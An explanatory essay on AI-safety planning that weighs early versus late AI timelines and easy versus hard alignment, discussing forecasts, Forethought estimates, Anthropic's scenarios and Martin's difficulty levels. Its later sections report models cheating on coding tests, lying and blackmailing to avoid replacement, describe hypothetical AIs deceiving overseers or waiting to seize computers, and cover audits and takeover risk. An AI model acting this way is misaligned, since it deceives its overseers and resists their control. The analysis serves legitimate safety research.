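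Even if AI automates AI research soon, events may move quickly or slowly afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the report's findings as strong evidence that this automation will come soon, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Progress has doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about such shortages. A shortage could still appear a little later. People would then have more time to act after automation, and a project that missed the 2027 date might still be useful.

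### When early AI is the likely case

This table shows the decision weight on an early scenario when work there has 3 or 10 times as much leverage as work in the late one. The lower rows apply to a planner who accepts the new forecasts.

| Credence in the early scenario | Weight with equal leverage | Weight with 3 times the leverage | Weight with 10 times the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 71% |
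| 40% | 40% | 67% | 87% |
| 60% | 60% | 82% | 94% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 98% |

At a credence of 20% in the early scenario, the planner needs to know whether the leverage factor is nearer to 3 or to 10 to decide which scenario should get most of the weight. At 60%, the early scenario gets most of the weight in every column because probability and leverage both favor it, so a rough estimate of leverage is good enough for many decisions.

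The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a planner shouldn't adopt its probabilities without adjusting for a possible slowdown. If a planner thinks automation by the end of 2027 has a 60% chance without a slowdown, and that there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the planner should use 45%. If the early scenario has three times the leverage of the later one, it would then get 71% of the weight instead of 82%.

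An earlier date can also reduce the leverage of work that hasn't started. A project started in late 2026 that needs a year to have any effect can't help with a crisis in mid-2027, even if it would have a great deal of leverage if the crisis came in 2029. The planner becomes more confident that advanced AI will come early, but has fewer things worth doing about it. Mowshowitz rejects plans that assume there will be more time than this, and also plans that depend on the crucial events happening in 2027 and have no fallback.

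The same arithmetic now makes leverage more important to people who want to plan for late AI. When early AI had a probability of 20%, they could cite the 80% probability of late AI. If early AI has a probability of 60%, work on the late scenario must have more than one and a half times the leverage of work on the early one to get most of the weight. At 80%, it must have more than four times the leverage.

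## Does effort count for more if advanced AI comes late?

The arguments for planning around early AI mostly compare how far extra work would lower the risk of takeover. Taylor and MacAskill wrote their January 2026 Forethought note partly because they thought this comparison was incomplete. Preventing a takeover does more good if the future that follows is good, and how good it is may depend on when advanced AI arrives. If humanity avoids an AI takeover in 2027 but a handful of people then seize permanent control of the world, much of the benefit is lost.

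### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Taylor and MacAskill split the good a planner can do into two parts. Takeover impact is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. Trajectory impact is the improvement the planner makes to that future, for example by preventing an AI-assisted coup, multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids takeover. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition of the note, gives a formula for the total gain within one scenario:

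gain = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

P is the chance of avoiding takeover. K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, on a scale where 0 is the value of a future after takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future. The letter b marks values by default, and x marks values if the planner acts. If a project raises P from 60% to 65% and K from 0.20 to 0.22, its takeover impact is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 and its trajectory impact is 0.65 × 0.02 = 0.013. The total, 0.023, equals the rise in P × K, so the formula does not double-count any of the gain.

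Work against takeover has more leverage in scenarios where the future would go well if takeover is avoided, and work on improving the future has more leverage where humanity will probably keep control. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 50% in an early scenario and 80% in a late one, the same improvement to the future would be worth 1.6 times as much in the late one. Taylor and MacAskill don't put numbers on these chances, but they think takeover risk is quite likely to be lower if AI comes later.

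### AI in 2027, 2035 or 2045

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, and better software drives most of the acceleration. Capabilities rise so quickly that one company or government might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. Governments and most industries outside software still make limited use of AI. The AI safety community's investments in AI companies have made it rich, but it probably can't spend most of the money usefully in time.

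By 2035, businesses and governments will have had about a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as that of early 2026. The United States will probably still lead, though there is a substantial chance that China will be ahead, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading American companies. By 2045, Forethought considers the two countries about equally likely to lead. People concerned about safety will have had twenty more years to accumulate money and knowledge, but they may have few good ways to spend the money if the field is crowded or leading AI development has moved to China.

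Ord's Forethought essay describes how different 2035 might look. Nine years before he wrote it, neither large language models nor the transformer design behind them existed. In another nine years, a burst bubble might have removed the current leaders, and unemployment might have reached double digits. Ord thinks people who take late scenarios seriously should tailor their work less closely to today's companies and politicians, and be less willing to compromise their values to please them. He also thinks they should avoid saying things that will discredit them if AI takes longer.

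### What extra years would bring

Taylor and MacAskill expect the safety community's money, staff and knowledge to keep growing if AI comes later. They base this on the 10 to 25% annual growth of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied many of the people and much of the money for AI safety. At those rates, a fund would grow to between 2.1 and 6 times its original size in the eight years between the 2027 and 2035 scenarios.

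Growth in other people's resources reduces this advantage. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption that each doubling of work brings the same gain, a fund that grows sixfold while total work on the problem also grows sixfold can do no more good than it could at the start. It gains by waiting only if it grows faster than total work. If marginal gains were instead inversely proportional to the square root of total work, the same fund could do about 2.4 times as much good by waiting. Taylor and MacAskill themselves expect governments, philanthropists and others to spend much more on takeover risk in later scenarios.

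Money might also buy a new kind of labor. If AI advances slowly after it takes over AI research, people could have a long period to safely use AI workers of roughly human ability. A foundation that needed a thousand more researchers could then run a thousand equally skilled copies of an AI worker at once, without recruiting or training anyone. This possibility is a large part of the case for donors to plan for later dates.

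Forethought gives two reasons to expect slower progress after a late automation of AI research. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Software improves fastest and AI will probably automate work on it first, so an early acceleration is likely to be quick. Second, if improvements are hard to find, AI will arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards. A late arrival would therefore be evidence for a slower pace in the 2045 scenario, but this second reason doesn't show that a law postponing AI would slow progress once the law expired.

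A slower pace would give institutions more warning and let them use AI to work on solutions. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's later views, describes how a sudden jump could take away the chance to learn from manageable harms, as people did with earlier, weaker versions of cars and guns. Five years of AI progress in one year might skip the accidents that would otherwise lead to regulation. It could also turn a company's one-year lead over its rivals into the equivalent of many years, which would concentrate power.

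Later AI would also arrive after eight to eighteen more years of science and philosophy. Researchers have publicly analysed some threats in depth only in the last few years, including AI-enabled coups, so they may well find better responses. But today's technical approach might be unusually safe. Developers first train current systems on human text, which gives them a deep understanding of human values and may make it easier to get them to act on those values. A system that had learned only by winning strategy games could be much harder to align. If late AI comes from a different approach, it may lack this advantage.

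Each year before superintelligence may also carry an elevated risk of engineered pandemics or war between great powers, so a longer wait would mean more exposure to these risks.

### The estimate, factor by factor

Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value of a future without takeover comes from the chance of reaching a near-best future. To reach one, humanity has to meet four conditions over the next century or so. It must avoid extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. It must also avoid other catastrophes. Enough people with power must have values that would lead them to good conclusions after proper reflection. Finally, those people must actually reflect well and bargain successfully with people whose values differ.

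Each probability is conditional on humanity having cleared the earlier hurdles, so the four can be multiplied. A fifth factor covers whatever else might prevent a near-best future, but Taylor and MacAskill had no strong view on how it varies with the date and set it to 1.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
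| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Total as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Total recomputed from the factors | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

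Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, so the printed total of 0.14 is too low. MacAskill's 2045 total is very slightly too high. Recomputing the totals reduces the 2035 scenario's lead over the 2045 one from 93% to 75% in Taylor's column and increases it from 58% to 62% in MacAskill's. The 2035 scenario still comes first in both columns.

Taylor's total for 2035 is four times MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill thinks those in power are much less likely to have good-enough values. This hardly affects which date to plan for, since both see a similar pattern across the three scenarios, but it does affect which work to do. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth only a quarter as much on MacAskill's figures, so he has more reason to try to improve the future instead.

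Forethought says extreme concentration of power is the main thing lowering the value of the 2027 scenario, but the factors in Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates don't quite support this. In relative terms, going from 2027 to 2035 improves the odds of avoiding extreme concentration by 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill, the odds of good-enough values by 14% and 22%, and the odds of good reflection and bargaining by 10% and 21%. This is partly because extreme concentration is defined strictly. A world run by 100 people doesn't count, so Taylor and MacAskill allow for it when they judge whose values will hold power.

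### The break-even point

The ratio of the printed totals is 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill. If a project would cut takeover risk by 1 point in the 2035 scenario, it has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if it would cut risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. The unrounded totals give thresholds of 1.31 and 1.56.

These corrections are small compared with the differences in neglectedness that some planners expect. Someone who could cut the risk three times as much in 2027 as in 2035 would still have about twice as much leverage in 2027. The corrections matter more in close cases. If a planner gives the 2027 scenario a probability of 60% and the 2035 scenario 40%, and could cut the risk equally in both, 2027 leads by 0.60 to 0.52 under Taylor's ratio. Under MacAskill's, 2035 leads narrowly, by 0.62 to 0.60.

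### Will the United States lose its lead?

The estimate relies heavily on China gaining ground. Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage in the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios, and the United States 85%, 55% and 35%. If China wins, Taylor puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50%. If the United States wins, the chance of a coup that concentrates power is 22%, 10% or 7%, depending on the date. For 2045 this gives a total risk of about 27%, of which 25 points come from China. (It also implies a 73% chance of avoiding extreme concentration, slightly below the 75% in Taylor's column.)

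It isn't obvious that the United States would lose its lead, and Taylor and MacAskill give only brief reasons for expecting it to. They argue that China may learn to make advanced chips, and that a later acceleration is more likely to depend on producing chips in huge numbers, which China may be better at. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which forecasts an American victory in the near term, partly agrees. It suggests that China may make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing sanctions poorly, but that robust enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay Chinese chip independence until the late 2030s. Ord points out that export controls may also backfire, because by 2035 they would have given China 13 years to build its own industry.

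If the critic is right, however, the case for later scenarios gets stronger. Suppose China's chance of a decisive advantage stays at 10% in 2035 and 2045, and the United States takes over the rest of China's share. On Taylor's other assumptions, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration rises to 88% in 2035 and 90% in 2045. The 2035 total rises to 0.30, 43% above the 2027 total instead of 31%. The 2045 total rises only to 0.19, but Taylor's low figure for good values in that scenario also partly reflects worries about China. If the last two factors were as favourable in 2045 as in 2035, both scenarios would score about 0.30.

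A planner could also doubt that Chinese leadership would make the future so much worse. In the note, MacAskill credits Taylor with one argument for doubt. If AI can generate extremely persuasive false ideas, an open society might fall for them, while a state that controls information might be able to keep them out.

### Which work suits which date

For work to prevent AI takeover, Forethought finds the most leverage in scenarios where advanced AI arrives in 2 to 10 years. Experienced people have the most leverage at the early end of that range and donors at the later end, because skilled staff would be scarcer than money if AI came soon. For work on improving the future, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios where advanced AI arrives more than ten years from now, such as in 2045.

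The advice for direct work has aged quickly, because the 2027 scenario left nearly two years in January 2026 but only about 13 months by early December. People already working on the problem can still use that time, but newcomers have lost much of the leverage they might have had.

Taylor and MacAskill are less sure about 2045. They think survival is more likely, but don't know whether the future would be easier or harder to improve. Researchers would understand the problems better and probably have more money, but they would have less influence over AI projects, especially if governments or Chinese companies ran them. In the earlier illustration, where the chance of avoiding takeover rises from 50% to 80%, late work still counts for more unless the improvement it can achieve is more than 37.5% smaller.

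Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on early AI, but he wrote in reply to Ord's Forethought essay that he found this counterargument the most sympathetic. It assumes that a large share of all work should go to improving the future, and that such work has more leverage when AI is late. He accepted neither premise, but was very uncertain. Someone could accept the second premise and still favour early scenarios overall if they thought preventing takeover was the more valuable kind of work.

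### How much slow projects lose

Ord concludes that a five-year book project keeps 80% of its value, after subtracting the 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first. This estimate is based on a broad forecast, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. On that forecast, a five-year project has to be 1.25 times as good as one that produces results immediately to be equally worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to PhDs, major career changes, new research fields and new organisations.

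Slow projects keep less of their value under shorter forecasts. The table uses each forecaster's own milestone, which is full automation of AI research for Greenblatt and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks for Lifland and colleagues.

| Forecast | Chance AI comes before a five-year project pays off | Value kept | Times better than an immediate project it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
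| Ord | 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| Greenblatt | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Lifland and colleagues, low end | at least 35% | at most 65% | at least 1.5 |
| Lifland and colleagues, high end | at least 65% | at most 35% | at least 2.9 |

The last two rows are limits because the November forecast covers only the period before 2028, while a five-year project that starts now produces results near the end of 2031. If half of the remaining probability fell between those dates, the project would keep between 18% and 33% of its value. It would then have to be three to six times as good as an immediate project.

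The forecast leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. A one-in-four chance of one lasting beyond 2031 would raise the value kept to between 38% and 49%. For someone who accepts the new forecasts, the case for starting a PhD or a book therefore depends largely on whether governments or companies will slow AI down. Mowshowitz is more cautious about 2027, but would still be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an automated AI researcher appeared by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. On that view, too, a five-year project that must finish before this milestone loses most of its value.

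Ord would reply that the best slow projects can be far more than six times as good. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord credits the organisation with thousands of times the impact he would have had by giving alone. He also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AI might come too soon, and he now counts it among the best things he has done. But Ord chose these examples knowing that they had succeeded, while a founder deciding today has to factor in the organisations that never grow. Giving What We Can has also had 17 years to grow, and a new organisation would get that long only if AI progress slowed or the forecast was badly wrong.

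The subtraction is crude. It counts a project that would finish after transformative AI arrives as worthless, although a PhD student may publish something useful in the second year. It also counts a project that finishes just before then as fully successful, although a movement or research field does most of its good after years of growth.

### Careers and work that must happen in order

Delaney leans towards early scenarios overall, but lists several reasons to act on longer timelines. One is that many people in AI safety are still junior, and they will have more influence if advanced AI comes late enough for them to become senior. This favours choices that speed up their development, such as a job with a good mentor. It is a weaker reason for them to start detailed research on 2045 scenarios now, since they could do that later with more skill.

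Some work can't go faster, however many people join. An international agreement might require shared evidence of danger, then a national position in each country, then negotiations, and then ratification. If each stage takes two years, work that starts now could succeed by 2035 but wouldn't help if advanced AI arrives in 2027. Delaney suggests that some agreements may be like this, and advises only people whose skills best suit such work to rely on longer timelines. But a government frightened by a serious accident might complete the same steps in months, and the early groundwork would then help whether AI came early or late.

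Politics is another reason to look beyond the next few years. Delaney notes that advocates who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to proposals for AI safety regulation may find more openings later. The presidential term ends in January 2029, so this could be a reason to focus on advanced AI arriving in 2030 rather than 2027, but it is little reason to focus on 2045. A later administration could also be less receptive.

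The last reason applies to people who think disaster is very likely. Card players use the phrase "playing to your outs" for planning around the few cards that could still win the game. Delaney applies it to AI timelines, because a pessimist may think that humanity's best chance is for AI to come late. For example, a pessimist might give early AI a 60% probability and a 10% chance of survival, and late AI a 40% probability and a 50% chance of survival. The overall chance of survival is then 26%, and late AI accounts for 20 of those 26 percentage points, so if humanity survives, AI probably came late.

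But the pessimist can't use that 77% as a decision weight, because it is a probability given survival. If a project would add 2 percentage points to the chance of survival in either scenario, early AI still has 60% of the weight. The weight on late AI rises only if effort raises the chance of survival more there. If the project raised that chance from 10% to 11% in the early scenario and from 50% to 53% in the late one, the expected gains would be 0.6 and 1.2 points, and late AI would have two-thirds of the weight.

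## Does effort count for most if alignment is moderately hard?

In the pessimist's last example, late AI outweighed early AI only because the project did more good where survival was already more likely. Many planners expect this pattern. They picture the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, nearly flat when failure is almost certain, steep in the middle, and flat again when success is almost certain. If they are right, work on alignment matters most when the problem is moderately hard.

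### The logistic success curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. His 2017 fictional dialogue for MIRI, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, discusses this curve. In it, an investor wants a security expert to advise a careless company that makes trading drones. The investor says that even raising the company's chance of building a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert answers that effort often multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. Some tactful advice might improve the odds against the company from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, but its chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If the company had started with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in its odds would have raised that chance to about 47%.

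On a logistic curve, each unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor. If q is the chance of success, the odds are q/(1 − q), and effort adds steadily to their logarithm, x. The curve is then

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and a small increase in x raises q by q(1 − q) times that increase. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 1%. A little effort therefore does about 25 times as much good at 50% as at 1%. The curve is also symmetrical, so a problem that researchers will almost certainly solve is as poor a target as one that will almost certainly defeat them.

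Suppose a planner thinks alignment has a 50% chance of being easy, a 20% chance of being middling and a 30% chance of being hard.

| Difficulty | Credence | Chance of success | q(1 − q) | Credence × q(1 − q) | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 98% | 0.0196 | 0.0098 | 15% |
| Middling | 20% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0500 | 76% |
| Hard | 30% | 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0059 | 9% |

The middling case is the least likely of the three, but it gets about 76% of the decision weight. It would get more than half the weight at any credence above about 7%. A project big enough to double the odds of success in every case would add 1 percentage point to the chance of success in the easy case, 17 in the middling case and 2 in the hard case. The middling case would again account for 76% of the expected benefit.

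An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree about what to work on. If the planner moved 20 percentage points of probability from the hard case to the easy one, the moderately hard case would keep the same weight, because effort does equally little good in both of those.

### How much depends on the curve

The 76% depends on the chance of success being close to 0% if alignment is very hard and close to 100% if it is easy. It changes a lot with less extreme chances or a different assumption about how progress is made.

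| Assumption | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, success chances of 98%, 50% and 2% | 15% | 76% | 9% |
| Logistic curve, success chances of 90%, 50% and 10% | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| First row, but effort shifts the log odds a tenth as much in the hard case | 16% | 83% | 1% |
| A 1% chance of a breakthrough that lifts success to 90% where it is lower | 0% | 23% | 77% |

The last row reverses the usual conclusion, because a breakthrough can add 88 percentage points to the chance of success in the hard case but only 40 in the middling one, and the hard case is also more likely. A planner hoping for a breakthrough should still prefer the middling case if a breakthrough is more than 3.3 times as likely there as in the hard case. That could easily be true, since a problem is often hard because nobody can find the key idea.

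The logistic curve would also be wrong if success required a threshold amount of work. If alignment takes 10,000 person-years of research and the field will manage only 4,000, one more researcher achieves nothing, while a programme that supplied the missing 6,000 would turn failure into success. But planners seldom know where such a threshold lies, and spreading probability over many possible thresholds produces a smooth curve again. The logistic curve can therefore be a reasonable guide for small amounts of effort even if the real process has a threshold.

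An overall 50% chance of success doesn't show that extra effort would help much. A planner who can't tell whether alignment is easy or hard might reach that figure by giving even odds to each, with a 98% chance of success if it is easy and 2% if it is hard. Extra effort does little good in either case. The LessWrong reply that placed the greatest influence where the chance of disaster is near 50% is therefore right only if effort could change the outcome.

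A single curve also treats all effort as interchangeable. *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Google's April 2025 safety plan because the whole plan fails if any one of eight conditions fails. If the conditions were independent and each 90% likely to hold, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. If seven were 90% likely and the eighth only 1%, the chance would be about 0.5%. On the logistic curve, that would be a reason to give up. But raising the weak condition by 5 points would add 2.4 points to the plan's chance, while raising one of the others by 5 points would add less than 0.03. The planner should work on the weak condition, or find an alternative that makes it unnecessary.

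### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the best-known use of this reasoning. It divides the range of possible difficulty into three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI system judges the answers against written principles. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than humans, so developers must not build one.

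Anthropic designed its research programme to help most in intermediate scenarios, where it thought safety research was likeliest to have an "outsized impact". It didn't expect research to reduce the risk much in pessimistic scenarios. Anthropic would instead collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent catastrophe, and warn governments and other institutions so that they could stop dangerous AI from being built. It also wrote that it should act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario, or one close to it, until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't.

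The two instructions are compatible because they apply to different decisions. A team choosing which technique to develop should ask where it would help most. A company deciding whether to train or release a more powerful model might make a mistake it can't reverse, so a 30% chance of the hard case matters even if safety research would do little good there.

Raising the alarm can also have much more leverage in the hard case than technical work. Suppose good evidence of danger would increase the chance of a successful halt in that case by 5 percentage points. At a 30% credence in the hard case, this adds 1.5 points to the overall chance of success, as much as a technical project that raised the chance of success in the middling case from 50% to 57.5%.

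Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog later described a procedure that could serve both purposes. Developers audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in the same ways, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks intractable. This works only if the audits detect the problem. Anthropic warned in its 2023 essay that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI, and in that case developers could find out too late.

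### When work for the easy case does harm

In 2023 Sammy Martin expanded Anthropic's three scenarios into a longer scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*. Martin warned that a strategy that is necessary if alignment is easy could cause an existential catastrophe if alignment is hard. Training larger models is an example, because it lets researchers refine existing techniques if those are sufficient but brings dangerous AI closer if they aren't. Anthropic considers access to the most capable models necessary for its safety research, but acknowledges that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

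Work suited to milder scenarios can also backfire. Training on human feedback makes a model more useful and better behaved on the surface. In a hard scenario, improving this training may just help companies sell more capable systems whose problems are harder to see.

In the formula, leverage is then negative in the hard case. The first example understates the possible harm because its 2% chance of success leaves out the possibility that governments stop development in time. A 2% chance can't fall by more than 2 points, or 0.6 points after multiplying by the credence. If governments had a 20% chance of stopping development in time, and reassuring safety results cut this to 10%, the loss would be 3 points overall. The same work would have to raise the chance of success in the middling case by 15 points to offset this, ignoring the small benefit in the easy case. Percentage weights are no help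 when some of the numbers are negative, so the planner should add up the gains and losses for each project.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Martin defines each level by the technique that would be sufficient to align transformative AI.

| Level | What would be sufficient | Work that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training that avoids clearly harmful goals | Preventing misuse, careless training and economic or geopolitical harm |
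| 2 | Human feedback | As for level 1, with careful use of feedback |
| 3 | Human feedback supplemented by AI feedback | As for level 2 |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people check work they couldn't check alone | Better oversight, and policies that give developers time to use it |
| 5 | Scalable oversight improved by AI researchers | Automating alignment research |
| 6 | Oversight that also examines a model's internal workings | Interpretability, the study of those workings |
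| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Containment, and studies of how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory of how AI systems generalise, developed in advance | Theoretical research |
| 9 | A new kind of AI that isn't based on deep learning | Research on alternatives, and stopping current development |
| 10 | Nothing | Proving the danger and stopping development |

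From level 4 upwards, good behaviour in training is no longer strong evidence of good intentions. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, illustrates this with Helper, an imaginary assistant that answers accurately whenever its trainers could catch a mistake. But it gives the false answer its overseers would prefer when they ask about an economic policy that no human expert can analyse. Better oversight might fix this. At level 6, an AI that schedules factory work might perform perfectly for years while waiting for a safe chance to seize more computers. Its overseers would need to look inside the system to detect this. At level 8 and above, capabilities rise so suddenly that lessons from weaker systems no longer apply.

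The steps between levels aren't equal, and Martin sees big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. The follow-up adds that the same amount of progress takes much more effort at level 7 than at level 3, and that the resources needed to check whether a technique works rise exponentially. This undermines the assumption that a unit of effort shifts the odds equally in every case, and is a reason to give the hard case less weight, as in the third row of the earlier table. Neglectedness is a reason to give it more weight. If the same progress takes ten times as much effort at a high level but a tenth as many people work there, and each doubling of effort brings the same gain, the two differences cancel out.

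Martin credits the idea of the scale to Chris Olah of Anthropic, who suggested supporting any useful method just beyond what researchers already do. According to the follow-up, this approach suits people who think alignment is probably easy. Those who put most of their probability on high levels of difficulty may do better to start with the methods needed there, because companies will perfect the simpler ones anyway to make their products useful. They should work on a simpler method only if nobody else would develop it, or if a harder method depends on it. The follow-up adds that for researchers who expect alignment to be either fairly easy or extremely hard, it can make sense to support both near-term techniques and theory, though their strategic position is harder to judge.

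### The case for staying with the hard problem

If a researcher thinks alignment is very hard and that this dooms everyone, leverage weighting doesn't by itself justify switching to an easier version of the problem. A workable plan for the hard version may still have higher expected value.

Suppose a researcher gives the hard case a probability of 80%, and the middling and easy cases 10% each. Doubling the odds of success in the hard case would raise the overall chance of success by 1.5 percentage points, and doubling them in the middling case would raise it by 1.7. Because these gains are so close, the researcher's own skills should probably decide which case to work on. A theorist who could double the odds in the hard case, but would only repeat other people's work in the middling one, should stay with the hard case.

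Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests counting progress differently, by giving every doubling of the odds the same credit, whatever the starting odds. In the first example, the decision weights would then equal the credences, and the hard case would get 30% instead of 9%. This approach is attractive because gains build on each other. Starting from a one-in-a-million chance, it takes about 20 doublings to reach even odds. After 15 of them the chance of success is still only about 3%, but the last five would be worth very little without the first 15.

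Averaging log odds is a useful way to score progress when a planner expects more to follow, but it gives wrong answers as a final goal. A gamble that is equally likely to lead to a 1% or a 9% chance of survival gives a 5% chance overall, so it is better than a guaranteed 4% chance. With averaged log odds, the gamble counts the same as a chance of about 3.1%, so the planner would turn it down.

### Political will

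The same reasoning applies to political will, meaning how much delay, expense and regulation companies and governments will accept to reduce the risk. If political will is very strong, other people will do much of the necessary work, but if it is very weak, nobody will adopt a slow or expensive safety measure, however good it is.

Suppose a planner gives strong will a 10% chance, moderate will 30% and weak will 60%. One technique would delay a new model by six months. It would cut risk by 4 points under strong will and 2 under moderate will, but companies would ignore it under weak will, so its expected reduction is 1 point. A second technique costs companies almost nothing. It would cut risk by 1 point under moderate will and 2 under weak will, but would add nothing under strong will because others would already have done better. Its expected reduction is 1.5 points, 80% of which comes from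 the weak-will scenario.

Plans therefore have to specify how much cooperation they expect. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* does this for Plan C, a scenario with a responsible company at the frontier. It suggests that developers would probably minimize global risk by accepting some risk of losing control early on, to leave more time for making the eventual handoff to AI safe. They would have less reason to accept that risk if a long international pause were available.

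Effort can also change political will directly, but campaigning can't make the technical problem easier. Greenblatt says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", and he has written that international coordination and heavy spending on safety could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7%. If the risk were 35% without such an effort, each percentage point added to the chance of the effort would cut overall risk by 0.28 points. In the logistic example, a technical project would have to raise success in the middling case by 1.4 points to cut overall risk by the same amount.

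People who expect alignment to be very hard rely on this route most. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. The choice between the two kinds of work remains open. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated it privately before publishing their final statements in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* Each persuaded the other on many points, and their positions moved much closer.

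### How hard does alignment look now?

Several researchers became more optimistic during 2025. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes the change in *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026. In early 2025, models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, were cheating on coding tests and lying. In other tests, most would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo.

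Anthropic measured progress with automated audits. One AI agent tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model, for example by telling it that it will soon be shut down, and a second AI judges the result. Between May and November 2025, each new generation of Claude models did better, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Adding some training data and tasks nearly eliminated one serious problem, in which an AI agent acts against its operators.

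Leike thinks only a small part of the improvement in the models' behaviour came from their recognising the tests. His evidence is that Anthropic removed a training dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the final model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. He says he can't vouch for other companies' models.

Others have changed their plans or forecasts. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer he had quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. If those figures are points on a single logistic curve, extra work would now do about a quarter as much good as he previously thought. Garriga-Alonso argues that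 developers can fail many times and learn from their failures, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. Like Taylor and MacAskill, he thinks it helps that models are trained on human text.

The disagreement is mainly about whether this will continue once AI systems are more capable than the people checking them. Leike himself says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models do. His team made little progress in 2025 on tasks where the right answer is a matter of judgement. He hopes to avoid aligning superintelligence directly by first building an AI that is as good as humans at alignment research and more trustworthy. This is roughly level 5 on Martin's scale.

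Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees that current models are fairly well aligned, but thinks this reveals little about the harder problems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he revisits three ways he had thought training might produce a misaligned model. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, at 5–10%, and he has since lowered this to 1–5%. He put the risk that later training selects a misaligned personality at 10–15%. Researchers have seen this happen, but so far the bad personalities have been easy to detect. He saw the largest risk, 20–25%, in training AI to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a company, because gaining power and hiding one's intentions help achieve such goals. Developers had done little of this training, so Hubinger thought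 the main danger was still almost untested. He supports automating alignment research, but warns that aligning the automated researcher might itself require solving some of the hard problems.

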